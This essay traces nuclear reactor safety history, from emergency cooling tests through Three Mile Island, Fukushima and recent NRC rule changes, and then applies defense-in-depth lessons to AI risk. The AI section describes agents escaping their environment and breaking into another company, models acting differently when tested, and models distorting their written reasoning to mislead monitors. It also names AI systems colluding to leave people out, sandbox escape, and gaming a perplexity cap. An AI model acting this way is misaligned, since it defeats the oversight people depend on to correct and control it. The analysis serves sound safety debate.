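### Emergency cooling: calculation ahead of experiment

When regulators began to depend on emergency cooling, nobody had tested it in a reactor. Engineers relied on computer models of what happens when a large pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam, and pumps force cold water in against the escaping flow.

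In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency core cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. Steam held back the emergency water, and most of the water left through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The AEC replied that the model was too small and too simple to represent a power reactor, and issued interim rules for emergency cooling in June 1971. Henry Kendall, Daniel Ford and others from the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rules at a public hearing that ran from January 1972 into the summer of 1973. Several of the government's own specialists testified that they doubted the computer models used to predict how emergency cooling would perform.

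In written testimony quoted by Drouin and colleagues, the AEC staff said that even excellent designs "must be acknowledged to be imperfect", and presented emergency cooling as part of the third line of defense. This did not answer the objection, because a backup protects only if it works.

The AEC responded with larger margins. Its final rules, issued in December 1973, lowered the limit on calculated cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (1,204°C). They also required analysts to make pessimistic assumptions, such as that the fuel gave off 20% more decay heat than the standard figure.

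The decisive experiments came five years later at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), also in Idaho, a working 50-megawatt reactor built to simulate pipe breaks. By its first large-break test with a nuclear core, in December 1978, about 70 power reactors were already running in the United States. The cladding reached roughly 520°C in that test and about 640°C in a higher-power test the following May. Water had surged back through the core in the first seconds and cooled the rods, an effect the licensing calculations left out.

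The emergency cooling worked in those tests, and the required margins were more than large enough. The tests left some questions open because LOFT's fuel rods were less than half as long as those in a power reactor, and some specialists suspected that the thermometers fixed to the outside of the rods had helped to cool them. In the 1980s, engineers in Germany built a full-size model of a reactor vessel's upper parts and found that emergency water got past the steam more easily in a wide vessel than small models had suggested. The critics had been right that the AEC lacked evidence for its claims, but the claims turned out to be largely correct. Once the evidence existed, the NRC changed its rules in 1988 to let plants use realistic calculations with a stated uncertainty, and some plants used the margin this freed to raise their power.

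### Three Mile Island, 1979

The hearings concentrated on the largest pipe breaks. The worst accident at an American power plant began with a small leak.

At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the control rods shut down the chain reaction within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out. This showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

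Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators had been trained to fear overfilling the system, and they judged how full it was by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the top of the cooling circuit. With the valve at the top of that tank open, steam forming in the rest of the circuit pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose even as the reactor was losing water. The operators responded by cutting most of the emergency flow. Nobody closed off the leak for two hours and twenty minutes. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half the core eventually melted.

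Much the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse in September 1977, when a relief valve of the same kind stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency water. That reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, and asked for clearer instructions for operators. His memos stalled inside the company, and no new instructions reached Three Mile Island.

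The single-failure rule did not help, because the operators' misunderstanding had disabled every emergency pump at once. That misunderstanding was a shared cause like the one in the calculation above, although it was not an equipment failure. In its first review, quoted by Drouin and colleagues, the NRC admitted that many of the events "were known to be possible" but that the designers had judged them too improbable to plan for. The 1975 risk study had been closer to the truth, since it found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than large breaks.

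About 20 tons of molten fuel ran to the bottom of the reactor vessel. The vessel held, although accident studies of the time generally assumed that a molten core would melt through it. Nearly ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the overheated cladding burned inside the containment and raised the pressure by about 28 pounds per square inch. The containment withstood this even though no one in the control room knew what was happening in the core. It could take about 60 pounds per square inch because its designers had sized it for the steam from a large pipe break. Some radioactive gas escaped through a neighboring building, but the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about a millirem, less than from a chest X-ray.

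### Fukushima, 2011

At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the three running reactors shut down correctly during a magnitude 9.0 earthquake on March 11, 2011. The earthquake cut the outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the site, which stood 10 meters above the sea. The operating company had designed the plant for a wave of 5.7 meters.

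The water destroyed the seawater pumps that carried away heat and flooded the basements that held generators and electrical panels. Two of the three reactors also lost their batteries, leaving their operators without instruments or lighting. All three cores melted over the next few days. The containments leaked under heat and pressure they could not withstand, and hydrogen explosions blew apart the buildings around them. The flood had disabled both the emergency cooling and most of what the operators needed to manage a severe accident, such as working gauges and power for the vent valves. The remaining defense was evacuation, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The prefecture has since attributed over 2,000 deaths to the hardships of evacuation and displacement.

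Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators kept supplying electricity, and it saved Units 5 and 6. It stood on higher ground at Unit 6 and was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps. At Onagawa, a plant closer to the center of the earthquake, a wave of about 13 meters stopped just short of the reactors. The company that built Onagawa had expected waves of only about 3 meters but built the plant at an elevation of 14.8 meters.

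The IAEA's 1996 report on defense in depth describes this type of accident. It lists flooding among the hazards that could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. The operating company had a more specific warning in 2008, when its engineers calculated that an offshore earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 meters onto the site, but managers doubted the assumptions and asked for more study.

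In *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017), Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, engineers at the French utility EDF, argue that the Fukushima accident confirmed the merits of defense in depth. An international workshop of regulators in 2013 also concluded that the approach had "worked well", but conceded that rare events can breach every layer. These conclusions are hard to test, because no accident could count against the doctrine if every success is taken to confirm it and every failure is blamed on poor application. The accident does count against measuring safety by the number of layers, because the plant had as many as others of its age.

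### Predicted and observed rates

The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted or destroyed the cores of five large power reactors. The observed rate is therefore about one accident per 7,000 reactor-years, or one wrecked reactor per 4,000. The rate would be higher if it included several partial meltdowns in small or early plants.

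If accidents happen at random, it is simple to calculate how surprising three of them would be at various true rates:

| Assumed rate of core damage, per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the committee's example) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 study) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (typical of many recent plant studies) | 0.2 | 0.1% |

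The accident record is compatible with the older, higher estimates but very hard to reconcile with an average of one in 100,000 for all the reactors that have run so far. Defenders of the recent studies can fairly reply that Chernobyl was an unusual design, that plants have made many changes since each accident, and that the 1975 study examined only two American reactors. But three accidents are too few to show how much better today's plants are. Fukushima also exposed a weakness in studies that treat each reactor separately, because a single tsunami wrecked three reactors there.

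### American rules in 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. Several of the resulting changes affect how much margin a plant must have, and most of them move toward the rationalist position.

Part 53, a new and optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor, became final in spring 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that an accident the designers plan for must not give anyone at the edge of the site more than 25 rem in two hours. For other events, applicants must show defense in depth and meet broad measures of risk. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the required safety margins as flexible.

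The NRC proposed wider changes on July 1, 2026, in a document of more than 550 pages. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), they would:

- let applicants depart from the general design criteria, which contain the single-failure rule, without a formal exemption
- let plants use calculated risk to show that a modification needs no prior approval
- allow reactors in more densely populated areas if a comparison of risks and benefits justifies it
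- offer a simpler alternative to the existing quality assurance rules

A separate NRC proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the legal limits. ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* quotes the agency's reason, which is that the requirement can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". Under draft guidance from late 2025, which PolicyRisk summarizes, designers sizing the emergency cooling would no longer have to assume that a coolant pipe could break at every conceivable point. In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of its expert committee. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology.

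NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the July proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", and the agency estimates savings of up to $1.86 billion. The argument has merit, since LOFT showed that some margins were larger than necessary and many of the old rules assume a large water-cooled reactor. IAEA doctrine also favors lighter requirements for very small reactors, because it bases the number and strength of the layers on how much radioactive material a plant holds and how easily it could spread.

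One objection to weakening the layers is that risk calculations are least reliable for new designs, because nobody has failure records for them. An NRC study of rules for future plants in 2007 gave lack of operating experience with new technology as a reason for defense in depth. Quality assurance affects every layer at once, so weakening it could raise the share of failures with a common cause, and that share matters most in the arithmetic. Distance from cities also protects people against accidents that are missing from the calculation. McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors, wrote that the NRC must make sure guardrails remain as it becomes more efficient.

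### How much the layers require people to know

Designers of a containment building need to know relatively little. They can use ordinary engineering calculations to work out how much steam the coolant can produce and how strong the building is, without knowing which valve will stick. They do need a rough upper limit on the heat and pressure the building will face, and the Fukushima accident exceeded that limit. The Windscale filters, which let much of the iodine through, had a similar limitation.

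Emergency cooling takes much more knowledge, because water and steam flowing past each other behave differently in a small model than in a full-size vessel. It took well over a decade of experiments to show that the pumps would perform as calculated. Managing a severe accident is harder still, because operators have to work out the state of a damaged reactor from instruments that may be wrong or broken. At Three Mile Island, the operators failed to do this even though most of their instruments still worked.

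To keep the layers independent, someone has to notice when two sets of cables share a room, or when every generator sits below the height of a possible wave. Noticing this takes little knowledge of nuclear physics, but if people miss it, calculations that treat the layers as independent will be wrong.

The reactor vessel has no backup, so its safety depends more on understanding than that of any other part. Neutrons slowly make its steel brittle, and nobody could reliably calculate how fast when the first power reactors started. Operators therefore keep samples of the same steel inside the vessel, closer to the core than the wall is, so that the samples become brittle faster than the wall. Every few years, operators remove some of the samples and break them to measure how brittle the steel has become.

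## The nuclear record in the argument about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, think that superhuman AI, like a reactor vessel, would have no backup, and that its builders understand it far too little. They argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the book's online companion uses Chicago Pile-1 as an example.

### The understanding argument

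The pile had few of the safety measures people now expect. It had no containment building or inspectors, and high school dropouts waiting to be drafted stacked the bricks. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares credit the good outcome to Fermi. He knew about delayed neutrons and knew that the reaction would grow exponentially, and he announced in advance which pull of the control rod would start that growth. "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater," they conclude. Inspectors and certified bricklayers would hardly have helped if nobody had known what was going on inside the pile.

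Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers have no comparable theory. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Kraus (2025) explains their reasoning. Developers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and a fairly simple procedure adjusts the numbers as it works through trillions of words. The finished numbers determine what the system does, but nobody can predict its behavior by looking at them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman system built this way to have goals that no one chose and the ability to defeat anyone who tried to change them. Engineers elsewhere can learn from an explosion at a nuclear plant, but they argue that nobody would be left to try again after a failure of this kind.

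They concede that Fermi could have been wrong, as other physicists were about the Castle Bravo bomb test. Its designers thought that lithium-7, part of the fuel, would do nothing, and the yield was three times what they expected. They do not say that Fermi should have called off his experiment, since it could not have destroyed humanity. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, another page of the companion, they agree that AI will differ and write that analogies "only apply in narrow ways". They even list ways in which AI could be easier to handle than a nuclear plant. For example, people who knew exactly what they were doing could choose a great deal about how an AI thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor.

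In January 2025, Yudkowsky had also compared AI companies with Chernobyl. Chernobyl is better evidence about how organizations behave than about the need for theory. The reactor's designers understood the flaw in the control rods by 1984, but nobody outside their ministry could make them fix it. If AI companies are like that, a theory of AI would not make them safe unless someone also had the power to make them act on it.

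### Testing the claim about Fermi

Fermi's group knew from his theory what to measure and why to stop just past the critical point. The theory did not predict exactly where that point was, and they avoided overshooting it by taking a reading every night. They also had several ways to shut the pile down if the theory was wrong. *If Anyone Builds It* is right about the site and the missing containment, but it leaves out most of the controls.

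Still, the foil counts were useful only to people who had the theory. A crew without Fermi could have recorded the same counts and not known that the plotted line would reach zero at the layer where the pile became critical, or that anything would change there.

Castle Bravo and the Hanford reactor both failed to match theory because, in each case, physicists knew that an isotope existed but not what it would do. The isotope at Hanford weakened the reaction, and 504 extra tubes of uranium were enough to make up for it, but the one in the bomb strengthened the reaction, so extra fuel could only have made matters worse. Reserves like Hanford's extra tubes protect builders when a machine does less than expected. An AI model that turned out weaker than expected would cost its developer money, while the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe comes from a model that turned out stronger.

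Louis Slotin and workers at Tokai-mura died from chain reactions that physicists could explain, so understanding was clearly not sufficient for safety. But the argument about AI depends only on understanding being necessary, and the best evidence against that is the protection that worked when nobody knew what had gone wrong. Operators at Los Alamos were protected from their own miscalculations because they ran the experiments from a quarter of a mile away. The containment at Three Mile Island withstood a hydrogen burn while the operators did not know the state of the core.

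Both of those protections depended on engineers being able to estimate a rough upper limit on how much energy a small assembly might release, or how much steam the coolant could make. Nobody has a comparable limit for what a superhuman AI could do, so it is hard to say how strong its containment should be.

### What AI developers understand

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, largely agrees that there is no adequate theory. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. He thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as models improve.

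Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, had not filled the gap by late 2026. Pachocki compares it to neuroscience. Researchers can find small mechanisms in a network, but its overall behavior "evades a description we can fully understand". He still has some hope of training monitors that read a model's internals directly. Such monitors could work without a full theory, much as people used indium foil to measure neutrons in an unfinished pile whose critical size they could not calculate. But Yudkowsky and Soares answer, as Kraus reports, that being able to see a problem is different from being able to fix it.

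So the premise that developers lack a theory like Fermi's looks secure. The harder question is whether they need one before they go on.

### Safety through successive versions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that developers will have more than one chance to get AI right. They write that cars, planes and electricity became safe because people built one version after another, tested each in the real world and fixed what went wrong. They see the same process in AI, since language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They think developers would be limited to a single chance only if AI jumped straight from harmless to unstoppable, and they expect a long period in between. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but could not take over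 the world.

Some researchers at the leading laboratories are also fairly hopeful, under certain conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, describes an easy case in which developers only have to train away bad behavior that they can readily detect. He compares the difficulty to that of building the steam engine and does not expect to fail if this turns out to be the real case. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes him and disagrees. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle in 1769, after inventors had spent decades improving steam pumps, and is said to have crashed it into a wall because it had no brakes. Pumps do not need brakes, so the earlier work had not revealed the problem.

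The same thing happened with small reactors. BORAX-I had no lid, so its tests did not show what water would do to the lid of SL-1. The milder SPERT tests gave no warning of the explosion that followed. Testing in steps worked as long as the same process determined the result, but it failed without warning when a different process became dominant.

The nuclear record supports Barnett and colleagues better than the technologies they mention do. Los Alamos moved its operators away from their assemblies, and fuel plants replaced wide tanks with narrow ones, before any theory of accidents existed. Those changes followed deaths, and they saved lives. But people often failed to act on warnings. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse, for example, led to no new instructions at Three Mile Island.

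AI has had warnings too. In August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. Pachocki adds that the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. People survived, noticed and studied this serious failure of control, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. The incident does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the fatal failure to come from a much stronger system.

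They reply to all evidence of this kind that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Kraus asks why they expect such a clean break, and finds no convincing answer. The physics of chain reactions shows that a break can occur during gradual progress. Nothing about the bricks changed at the pile's critical layer, but the reaction behaved differently above it, as the physicists had predicted from a simple equation. Neither side has such an equation for AI, so steady improvement from one model to the next does not rule out a break, and the analogy cannot show that there will be one.

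*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* breaks the problem down further. It proposes that developers first build an AI they can trust with research tasks that take a human expert a year. That AI would build a slightly more capable one that can be trusted with two-year tasks, and so on, so that no system would have to align one much smarter than itself.

If each step in such a chain had a 99% chance of preserving what the developers wanted, twenty steps would preserve it only 82% of the time. The essay argues that errors would shrink, because an AI that mostly follows instructions would try to make its successor follow them better. A reader replied that an AI doing alignment research might instead make changes that help it avoid oversight, and that people would struggle to tell the difference. In a reactor, this would be a dispute about the sign of a feedback coefficient, and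 engineers would settle it by measurement. They could still be surprised, as at EBR-I, where a fast positive effect acted before a slow negative one. Nobody has measured either effect for AI systems that train their successors.

### Looking for a number like k

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They suggested perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

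Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier. A model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss, or log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)

where N is the number of pieces and each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures. The last column is calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms, and gives the typical probability of the correct next piece.

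| Model | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Loss has a clear advantage over simpler measures, such as the computing power used in training, because it also reflects how efficiently that power is used. A member of the testing organization METR, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would miss that gain, just as a cap on tons of uranium would have missed what Fermi and Szilard gained by gathering it into lumps.

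Unlike k, loss has no known special value. Physicists knew before they built anything that a reaction would sustain itself when k was exactly 1. Nothing in the table shows that a model would begin to make discoveries in mathematics at a loss of 0.76, and OpenAI found this out only by reaching that loss. A developer can extend the curve to forecast next year's loss, but not to predict what a model with that loss will do. The imaginary scientists in *If Anyone Builds It* are in the same position. They are sure that a pile of bricks becomes dangerous at some size, but they cannot agree on what size. One character argues that their disagreement is a reason to stop stacking bricks.

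Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses of a perplexity limit that Pachocki himself names. Laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures, loss is a poor guide to specific dangers, it misses progress made after pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go. They add that a developer could game the limit. It must be possible, they write, to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think that a limit on perplexity, as one part of a larger scheme, would be better than none.

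Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 describes them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

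The most serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 also has about the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Walther Bothe had a similar problem when he tested graphite without uranium.

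Kaplan also objects that companies could easily get around a limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as strong. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The designers at Windscale similarly traded one danger for another when they chose air cooling to avoid a runaway reaction, and the air later fed a fire.

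### A subcritical measurement for AI

Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This last measure is the closest thing in these proposals to k.

Suppose human researchers make a steady stream of improvements to AI, and each improvement lets AI systems find r more. Those lead to r² more, and so on. Total progress is then

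1 + r + r² + ... = 1 / (1 − r)

times what people would achieve alone, which is the formula for neutrons in a subcritical assembly. If AI has doubled the speed of research, r is 0.5. If it has made research ten times faster, r is 0.9. At 1 the process no longer needs people, a condition that AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. A laboratory that measured the speed-up could therefore plot its inverse and watch for the line to approach zero, as Fermi did with his foils.

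This is a much cruder tool than Fermi's. Neutrons are all alike and a counter can register them, but research progress has no agreed unit. The value of r could also fall as the easy improvements run out or computers become scarce, and the line might then never reach zero. It could rise suddenly if AI learned to do a step that had always needed a person. Even so, a rough measure of the right quantity may be more useful than an exact measure of something else. Lorica also singles out the share of development work that AI does and progress in monitoring as the things to watch in 2027.

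The pile's operators had time to react past the critical point because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. Physicists had measured these delayed neutrons before the pile ran, so they knew how far past that point they could let it go. AI development also has delays, since training runs take time, experiments need computers, and factories have to make the chips. But nobody has worked out how far AI could improve itself before these delays stopped mattering. The delays may also shrink as AI advances. Pachocki expects AI to improve the hardware it runs on.

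Perhaps the best argument for the limits that Altman and Brockman want is that required pauses would create an artificial delay. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that their proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh about limits that loosen, since American regulators relaxed their emergency cooling rules in 1988 with good experiments to justify the change, but it is fair about the missing details. The rod limit at Chernobyl had no alarm and was not fully explained, and the operators went below it. Pachocki himself wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards.

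### Would the barriers be independent?

Nuclear engineers use several barriers to compensate for gaps in their knowledge, and AI developers are assembling a similar set. Pachocki describes training that rewards good behavior, training data chosen to encourage it, and monitoring of a model's reasoning and possibly its internals. Kraus suggests using cheap models to review everything a more capable model writes, and tightening security at AI companies and biological laboratories so that an escaped model could do less.

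The two kinds of training do seem to fail in different ways. According to Pachocki, rewarding good behavior works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. Choosing the right data gives a model decent habits of thought, but these may not last through hard training on difficult goals. The model can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. That would presumably also mislead a monitor that reads those thoughts, so a single cause could weaken both the training and the check on it. When developers reward good behavior, an AI usually does the grading, and it may have the same blind spots as the model.

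The steam engine essay gives a more extreme example. A model smarter than its developers might pass the tests that caught its predecessor, find a hole in the sandbox (the sealed environment where it runs), or talk someone into releasing it. One ability could therefore defeat the tests, the sandbox and the human approval, even though they look like separate barriers. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object to using AI systems to watch each other, because the systems might cooperate and leave people out.

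Safety barriers for AI can also fail together from a shared cause. If three barriers each fail once in 100 times, and half of each one's failures come from a cause common to all three, they will fail together about once in 200 times. Nobody knows what that share is for AI, and it may well grow as models improve. The height of the tsunami at Fukushima, by contrast, did not depend on how good the plant's pumps were.

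Secure laboratories can protect people even if no one knows why a model misbehaved, just as the Windscale filters caught dust regardless of what started the fire. But the laboratories may stop only the dangers their designers planned for.

### Readings that depend on who is watching

Kraus doubts that these comparisons can settle much. He writes that analogies can mislead, especially for a technology with no clear precedent, and that anyone can find one to suit their position. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nuclear weapons do not copy or improve themselves. One might reply that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI developed from mostly harmless chatbots. Barnett and colleagues come closer to rejecting such comparisons altogether. They complain that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence from existing models.

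Their objection is strongest where AI differs most from a reactor, in that a capable AI may recognize a test and behave differently during it. A reactor's instruments can mislead people, as a light did at Three Mile Island and badly placed thermometers did at Windscale, but the error is the same whether or not anyone is looking, and an engineer can find it by checking one instrument against another. If an AI system behaved well only under test, its test results could still be reassuring when people needed a warning. Pachocki treats this as a central problem, writing that future systems must hold to human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them.

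Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we can learn little from a model's friendly behavior, because developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would let you suspect that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting. This is real evidence about current models, but weaker evidence about a model that could succeed if it plotted and whose behavior nobody has yet seen.

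AI also has an advantage over reactors. Kraus notes that engineers can stop training a model, examine it, invent new tests and change it. Nobody could pause the Chernobyl runaway after three seconds to see what the control rods were doing. Developers can also try to build monitoring tools that training does not encourage a model to deceive. OpenAI's main attempt relies on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI rewards the results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training does not encourage the model to hide its intentions there.

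Pachocki reports that this instrument is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He thinks researchers may be able to fix some of this, but he expects AI progress to be limited more and more by how much confidence people have in monitoring. OpenAI wants the first of its proposed limits to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.
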